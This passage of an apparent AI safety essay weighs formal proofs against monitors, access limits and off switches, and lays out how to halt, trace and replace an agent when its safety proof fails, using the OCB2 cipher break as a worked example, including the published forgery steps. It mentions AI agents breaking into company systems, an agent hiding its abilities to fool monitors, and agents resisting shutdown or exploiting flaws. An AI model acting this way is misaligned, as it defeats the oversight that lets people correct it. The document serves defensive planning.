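An optimist would deny the first premise by saying that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on people and devices whose reliability can only improve so far. They add that near-perfect safety takes precise control, while careless use of great power is enough to do damage. Having AI build the protections doesn't solve the problem. Even if AI's power to protect usually matches its power to harm, protection will sometimes fall behind, and the later this happens, the more damage it does.

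Others would accept that failures will happen and try to limit the harm. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing antiviral drugs, but they point out that measures which make the timing of failure less predictable can raise the average damage. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before a failure. A failure after exactly five years does 25 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come after two years or eight, the average delay is still five years, but the average damage is (4 + 64)/2 = 34 units.

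The argument's weakest assumption is that the early failure will prevent the later one. In the example, if developers carry on as before, the 10,000 early deaths add to the later million instead of replacing them.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it means that the first successful attack is much bigger, but we should obviously do it. They reply that AI may be different, because an early disaster might lead people to take precautions that prevent a later one. They add that calmer progress might attract more money and make the worst disaster happen sooner. They accept that the overall effect is complicated.

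The answer therefore depends on how people react to small failures. After its Claude models carried out break-ins, Anthropic changed its safeguards and went on developing new models. Those incidents killed nobody, so they are weak evidence of how people would react to 10,000 deaths. But they suggest that small failures lead to repairs more readily than to a halt. Repairs are valuable, and a team that detects small failures can make repairs without waiting for a disaster.

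The third premise also fails for some measures. Limiting an agent's access keeps it less powerful, so the limit doesn't raise the level of power at the first failure unless people treat it as permission to build something stronger. A proof can also raise that level if a company relies on it to give an agent control of something that humans would otherwise have controlled. A team can act on the argument without accepting all of it, by not automatically treating a clean record or a finished proof as a reason to expand the agent's powers.

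### How positions have changed

Yudkowsky and Soares no longer say that the world needs provably safe AI. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that a proof that a superintelligent AI will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because any such proof could rest on a mistaken picture of the world. Even if a proof were possible, they doubt it would be worth what it would take, and they approve of taking justified risks.

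This is less of a reversal than it looks, because MIRI had denied in 2013 that proofs could give certainty, and Yudkowsky had said the same in 2005. Their recommendations have changed more. The 2013 post encouraged people to do the mathematics, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares now compare AI development to a car heading for a cliff and want development to stop. They don't think backups would be enough either, because they expect disaster by default rather than a small remaining risk that better safeguards could reduce. If both proof and outside measures seem inadequate for a particular agent, developers can also choose not to build it.

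ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which has a total of £59m according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, had set aside £18m to train specialised AI systems that would use its verification tools. Dalrymple, who was then running the programme, cancelled this plan shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected, so he thought ordinary models would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway. He had already judged it more likely than not that he would choose none of the applicants.

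The £18m, about 30% of the total, went to the tools themselves. ARIA also widened their purpose from controlling physical systems to checking software, hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He chose information technology partly because, in that field, society had less time to prepare and results come faster.

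ARIA still funds work on proof, and now spends more on proof tools than it had planned. But it has moved away from the hope that countries would agree to put powerful AI behind a gatekeeper, and towards proofs that protect the things an AI might attack. This seems a sensible response to faster progress, because a verified firewall is useful even if nobody proves anything about an AI's goals. The programme still depends on AI that people can steer, and Ammann says it is an open question whether that will remain a reasonable assumption through 2030.

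### How each protection fails

Proofs and outside measures tend to fail in different ways, and how they fail matters as much to a team as how often. The table shows how each usually fails.

| What fails | How fast | How people find out | Chance to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof or proof checker | All at once, for everything that relies on it | Someone finds the bug or exploits it | Good before deployment, doubtful afterwards |
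| Specification | At once or bit by bit, wherever the gap matters | Formal checks show nothing; people notice the harm | Good for small harms, if the agent accepts correction |
| World model | Suddenly, or slowly as the world changes | Run-time checks, if the sensors cover the error | Good if the alarm comes early enough |
| Decision theory | Suddenly, in an unfamiliar situation | Ordinary tests may show nothing | Poor, because the same error may affect shutdown |
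| Monitor or human reviewer | Usually gradually, as the agent improves or people tire | Planted faults show a falling catch rate | Good while the missed actions are minor |
| Access limit | Suddenly, when the agent finds a way out | Logs or attempted break-ins by testers | Depends on what the agent does outside |
| Off switch or backup controller | Suddenly, when someone needs it | Regular drills | Good during a drill, poor in an emergency |

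If a proof and an outside measure seem equally reliable, one reason to prefer the outside measure is that people can notice it getting worse. For example, a monitor might catch 95% of planted faults one month and 90% the next, whereas a flawed proof shows no change before someone finds the error. However, the decline is visible only if somebody keeps planting faults, and an agent that deliberately hides its abilities could keep the figures steady until it no longer needs to hide them.

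### What should decide the balance

How far to rely on proof depends most on whether the agent's actions can be reversed. If a hospital's agent books an appointment at the wrong time, someone can change it, so finding the error the next day is soon enough. A team can rely mostly on outside measures for tasks like this, because each failure provides information and does little harm. A proof is more attractive for irreversible actions, such as releasing a virus, because it can cover situations nobody has tested, but the harm from a gap in the specification would also be permanent. For such actions, a team should want a proof, an independent check before each action, and the option of denying the agent that power.

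Monitors and reviewers become less reliable as the agent overtakes the people overseeing it, which strengthens the case for proof. But a very capable agent is also harder to model and better at finding gaps in a specification, which weakens that case. Proofs about small, fixed barriers hold up better than proofs about the agent's overall behaviour, because the barriers don't become more complicated as the agent improves. If a team has neither a sound theory of the agent nor a barrier it trusts, the sensible choice is not to run it.

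A team can more easily judge how precisely the task can be described. Two engineers would agree about whether a program had obeyed "Send data only to these twelve addresses", but they might disagree about "Don't harm patients". To test a description, the team can ask several people to classify 100 borderline cases independently. If they disagree about 20 of them, a formal specification would have to classify those 20 one way or the other, and no proof could show that it had classified them correctly. Human review is more useful for those cases, since people can consider each one and change their minds.

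Time constraints are usually a reason to favour outside measures, because a half-finished monitor already catches some problems, while an incomplete proof may guarantee nothing. If a proof about an agent's goals would take three years, and there is a 50% chance that someone will deploy such an agent within two, the proof has at least a 50% chance of coming too late. AI has made proving much quicker, but people still need time to agree on a specification and compare a world model with reality.

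Since nobody knows when dangerous systems will arrive, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend an "anytime" portfolio, which provides the best protection available whenever it is needed. The portfolio includes partial successes such as verified sensors, remote off switches and limits on where a machine can go.

A team with a month to prepare should restrict the agent's access and rehearse switching it off. With a year, the team could also prove that the off switch and the code around it work. Proofs about the agent's goals and decision theory are worth starting early because they take longest, but the team shouldn't plan on having them.

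## What to do when a flaw is found

Suppose a team is relying on a formal guarantee to run an agent, and a researcher reports a mistake in the proof. Finding out whether the mistake matters may take months, and the agent is still running in the meantime.

Cryptographers faced this problem in 2018, when two researchers broke OCB2, an encryption method that had a published security proof and was part of an international standard. That experience is a good guide to the early decisions, but a weaker one when an agent has already acted on its own.

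### Whether to stop the agent

The first response should depend on the kind of flaw:

| Flaw | What may still be true | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the proof | The claim itself | Restrict the agent while some people try to repair the proof and others try to refute the claim |
| False claim | A weaker claim, at best | Stop, unless something outside the agent rules out the cases where the claim fails |
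| Specification that omits something | The proof, as far as it goes | Stop if the agent could cause the omitted harm; otherwise restrict it |
| False assumption about the world | The claim, wherever the assumption holds | Keep the agent to conditions where the assumption holds, or stop it |

If an open window makes the thermostat's world model false, the owner can close the window, and the proof applies again once the room is back in range. If the heater is producing carbon monoxide, the owner has to switch it off at once, because the guarantee doesn't limit how much it produces. Operators also need to stop an agent whose decision theory is flawed, even if the theorem is valid, because the same flaw may affect whether the agent accepts shutdown.

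A gap in a proof is the hardest flaw to judge. Gwern's collection of mathematical errors suggests that the claim being proved will usually survive, as it did for GCM, a widely used alternative to OCB2. *Breaking and Repairing GCM Security Proofs* (Iwata, Ohashi and Minematsu, 2012) showed that both of GCM's original security proofs relied on a false lemma, and then repaired them. The repaired guarantee was weaker than the original, but *GCM Security Bounds Reconsidered* (Niwa, Ohashi and colleagues, 2015) later strengthened it by cutting a constant from about 4 million to 32.

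Rough numbers can help a team decide. Suppose repairs will take 30 days, and stopping the agent costs 1 unit a day. If the claim is false, there is a 1% chance each day of an accident that costs 1,000 units, which adds up to a 26% chance over the 30 days. Restricting the agent costs 0.3 units a day and makes an accident a tenth as costly. The expected costs are then:

| Response | Gap found, with a 10% chance that the claim is false | Claim known to be false |
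|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 26 | 260 |
| Restrict | 9 + 2.6 = 11.6 | 9 + 26 = 35 |
| Stop | 30 | 30 |

Restricting the agent has the lowest expected loss when the team has found only a gap in the proof, but stopping it is better once somebody has a counterexample. If an accident would cause a loss of 100,000 units, the team should stop the agent even for a gap, because restricting it would have an expected loss of about 269 units, which is more than the loss from stopping it.

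### How OCB2 failed

A block cipher uses a secret key to scramble a fixed-length block of data. OCB2 applies a block cipher to longer messages, so that outsiders can neither read a message nor change it without the recipient noticing. The sender attaches a *tag*, a short code that the recipient recalculates and compares to detect changes.

Phillip Rogaway published OCB2 in 2004 with a proof that it is secure if the underlying cipher is. It became part of the standard ISO/IEC 19772 in 2009. At the end of October 2018, Inoue and Minematsu showed how to forge messages in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*. They had noticed what looked like a tiny flaw in the proof while re-reading it for educational purposes. They believed OCB2 was secure, so they first tried to repair the proof, but after several attempts they found an attack instead.

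The proof combined a result that a component called XEX* is secure with a result that OCB2 would be secure if it used an ideal version of that component. Minematsu (2018) explains in *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption* that the mistake was in how the proof joined these results. XEX* can combine a block with a secret mask either only before encrypting it or both before and after. It is secure only if nobody uses the same mask in both ways.

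OCB2 breaks this rule. Its mask depends on the block's position, and it applies the mask once for the last block of a message and twice for the others. The first block is the last one in a one-block message but not in a two-block message, so the same mask can be used both ways.

The attack takes only a few lines. Let E stand for encryption with the secret key, and ⊕ for combining two strings bit by bit so that any string combined with itself gives all zeros. The masks are multiples of a secret value L, with 2L ⊕ 6L = 4L. The public constant λ encodes the length of a full block.

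1. The attacker gets the sender to encrypt a two-block message consisting of λ and any block M₂. OCB2 turns λ into C₁ = E(λ ⊕ 2L) ⊕ 2L, and M₂ into C₂ = M₂ ⊕ E(λ ⊕ 4L).
2. The attacker knows M₂ and C₂, and combines them to get E(λ ⊕ 4L).
3. The attacker sends the recipient a single encrypted block, C₁ ⊕ λ. It is the last block of its message, so the recipient decrypts it by combining it with E(λ ⊕ 2L), which equals C₁ ⊕ 2L. The result is λ ⊕ 2L.
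4. The correct tag for this message is E(λ ⊕ 2L ⊕ 6L), or E(λ ⊕ 4L). The attacker already has that value from step 2 and has attached it, so the recipient accepts the forgery.

This works with any block cipher. An attacker who sees the decrypted result in step 3 also learns L, and Inoue and Minematsu used that to forge messages of almost any content.

Their paper said that the attacks didn't reveal what was in other people's messages. About two weeks later, Bertram Poettering showed that OCB2 didn't keep messages confidential either. Three days later, Iwata (2018) showed in *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2* how an attacker could recover a message's full text. A response based on the first paper alone would have been wrong within three weeks. A team that learns of a counterexample to a guarantee should therefore assume that worse ones will follow.

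On 7 January 2019, about ten weeks after the first attack, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2019), the committee responsible for the standard, announced that people should stop using OCB2. The original argument works with a small repair, which is to apply the mask twice for the last block too, but the committee still withdrew OCB2. In November 2020, ISO (2020) published a new edition of the standard that leaves out OCB2 and keeps GCM.

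### Finding everything that relied on the claim

After a flaw is found, someone has to check what else it affects. Minematsu checked OCB2's relatives for the two features that made the attack possible: a last block that gets only one mask, and a mask that another message can use twice. OCB1 and OCB3, the versions before and after OCB2, use separate masks for last blocks that get only one mask, so the attack doesn't work on them. Another relative applies every mask once, and a fourth applies every mask twice, so neither can mix the two. Checking for these features was more informative than checking which methods had "OCB" in their name or came from the same designer.

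A fix took longer to reach the people who used OCB2. *Attacks only get better* (Iwata, 2020) reported in January 2020 that the encryption library SJCL still included OCB2. The note-taking app Joplin used OCB2 through SJCL, and its developers had decided to wait for SJCL's developers to act. In April 2020, they announced that Joplin had moved to a different encryption method (Joplin, 2020). The change didn't protect notes that were already encrypted, so users had to run a tool to re-encrypt them, which Joplin's developers suggested leaving on overnight.

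If a proof about an AI agent turns out to be wrong, its developers would have a lot to trace. Other proofs may use the false claim as a step. Copies of the agent may be running elsewhere, and the agent may have relied on the claim when approving successors.

Suppose every agent builds three successors, so the original has 363 descendants after five generations. If the flaw is in an axiom that every approval used, all 363 are suspect. If it affects only the approval of one third-generation agent, that agent and its 12 descendants are suspect. Valid proofs about those 12 don't clear them, since they may have inherited a wrong goal. A team can limit its search to these 13 agents only if it has recorded which agent approved which, and on what assumptions.

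The agent's past actions need checking too. Suppose the hospital's agent has made 10,000 decisions a day for 60 days, and reviewing each one takes ten minutes. Reviewing all 600,000 would take 100,000 hours. If the hospital can tell from its records that only 0.5% of them depended on the false assumption, it can review just those 3,000 in 500 hours.

### Replacing a component instead of patching it

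Littlewood and Rushby's method for combining two layers counts the chance that the simpler layer is perfect in the system's favor. Under their rule, if testing or verification finds a single fault in that layer, engineers can no longer claim perfection and must replace the whole layer. The rule applies to the final evaluation, and developers may still be allowed to find and repair faults at earlier stages.

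In the earlier example, where the complicated layer had a 0.001 chance of failing, the limit on the risk was 0.00002. If engineers find even one fault in the simple layer, its chance of imperfection rises from 0.01 to 1, and the limit rises to 0.00101, about fifty times higher.

A fault in a layer is evidence about how the team works, so the old estimate of the chance of a fault no longer holds, even after the fault is fixed. Suppose we thought there was a 90% chance that the layer came from a careful process, which leaves a fault in 1% of its products, and a 10% chance that it came from a careless one, which leaves a fault in 50%. The chance of a fault was then 5.9%. Finding one raises the chance that the process was careless from 10% to about 85%. If each process is as likely to have left a second fault as a first, the chance that the patched layer still has one is about 43%.

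For an agent, replacing the component would mean producing a new guarantee, preferably with people who didn't work on the old one. Editing one line of the specification and rerunning the prover only patches the old guarantee.

A replacement can have its own faults. OCB3 was the obvious substitute for OCB2, and according to Bernstein (2018), Rogaway had been recommending it for years. Liénardy and Lafitte's *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces* (March 2023) showed that OCB3's proof also depended on a condition that the theorem didn't state. The proof fails for nonces (numbers that the sender uses only once) shorter than six bits, which OCB3's specification allows. With an empty nonce, a forged message has a 1 in 8 chance of success, although the theorem put the limit at 1 in 2¹²¹. Requiring longer nonces solves the problem, and several programs already did so.

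### Running with a known flaw

Mumble, a voice chat program, kept using OCB2 with a countermeasure, which Klass's *Mumble 1.3.1 Release Announcement* (2020) lists among the security fixes of 8 June 2020. Mageia's *MGASA-2020-0315* (2020), a security notice for the Mageia operating system, explains why this seemed reasonable. The most powerful attacks require the attacker to choose the nonce, but Mumble's nonce is a fixed counter. The simpler attacks require a way to get messages both encrypted and decrypted, and Mumble didn't seem to offer both at the same time.

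This is a good model for restricted running because the developers worked out what an attack would need and checked whether their program provided it. But they had to do without a proof, and the notice describes the protected program as almost certainly safe, "merely lacking formal proof". The countermeasure also caused lost data and audio faults, which version 1.3.4 of Mumble fixed. A team that restricts an agent in a hurry should expect similar side effects, and in a hospital they could be more serious than audio faults.

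### The same flaw at three stages of an agent's life

A flaw is easiest to handle before deployment, when the team can keep the agent switched off and no customers depend on it. Companies already withhold models for safety reasons. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". But a withheld agent can still do harm if it is running in tests. The agents that broke into other companies' systems in July 2026 were being tested at the time. If the flaw is serious, the team should stop the internal copies too.

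After deployment, an agent whose actions are all reversible can often keep doing part of its job. If the flaw affects how the hospital's agent registers cures, the hospital can take that task away, correct the false registrations and let the agent go on booking appointments. But actions may be reversible only for a limited time. Staff can easily correct a false registration the next day, but not after a doctor has relied on it to stop a patient's treatment. The team should therefore start with the actions that are about to become permanent.

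If the agent has built successors, the team should first prevent all of them, including the original, from building more, or the number to check will keep growing during the search. The team then has to stop every successor whose approval relied on the flawed claim. It shouldn't ask the original agent which ones are safe, because the flaw puts that agent's judgement in doubt. It needs a list of successors that the agents can't edit. If some successors run on computers that the team doesn't control, stopping the original may achieve very little.

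### Why an agent would be harder to withdraw

The flaw in OCB2 could cause harm only if an outsider found and used it, and OCB2 could not resist during the two years the committee took to remove it from the standard. An AI agent with a harmful goal could exploit a flaw itself. It might have found the flaw before any researcher did, and it would learn from a public report that people were about to act.

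Publishing a flaw could reveal it to the agent, but keeping it secret also hides it from most of the people who could show how serious it is. Cryptographers learned how bad the OCB2 flaw was within three weeks because the first paper was public and others could build on it. One compromise is to arrange in advance for outside experts to study any flaw on computers the agent can't reach.

OCB2 had also received far more scrutiny than a new agent would. Minematsu lists six outside analyses of the OCB family between 2002 and 2017, covering questions such as how close attacks could come to the proven limits and what happened when people misused the method. None revealed the mistake, which had been in print since 2004. A guarantee for an agent might be a few months old, and if the agent rewrites itself, the reviewers may be studying a version that no longer runs.

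Finally, users of OCB2 could switch to one of the five other methods already in the standard. A hospital with one verified agent has no alternative unless it has kept an older version or can do the work without an agent.

### What to prepare

A team needs a way to stop the agent and all its copies and successors, and it should test and time this method on the real system beforehand. If stopping everything takes six hours, an agent that acts once a second will take another 21,600 actions after the decision to stop.

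Returning to an earlier version helps only if that version doesn't have the same flaw. Returning to OCB1 would have avoided the attack on OCB2, because changes between the two versions had introduced the flaw. If the flaw is in a decision theory that every version has used, no earlier version will help, and the hospital's staff will have to take over. Before a flaw is found, the team should check whether the older version can still read current records and should test emergency restrictions.

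The team also needs a record of every assumption behind the guarantee, with the proofs, successors and types of action that depend on each. Liénardy and Lafitte draw a similar lesson from OCB3: whoever writes a proof should list every assumption, so that the people who use the result can concentrate on meeting them. For an agent, each entry should also include a way to detect that the assumption has failed. Otherwise the team may find out only when an outsider reports it.

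Someone must also have the authority to halt the agent. Joplin's long wait for another team shows what can happen when the people at risk leave the decision to somebody else. The team should name one person and a deputy, make sure one of them is always available, and let either stop the agent without permission from the people who would lose money by it. A mistaken halt should not count against them, or they will wait until they are certain, which in OCB2's case happened only after somebody had an attack.

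Restarting the agent should be harder than stopping it. The person who halted it and someone who didn't work on the repair should both have to agree, after seeing the new guarantee and the results of the search for affected successors and actions. If the agent runs under restrictions instead, the team should set a deadline for the repair when the restricted operation begins. If nobody has repaired the proof by then, the agent should stop, even if nothing has gone wrong.
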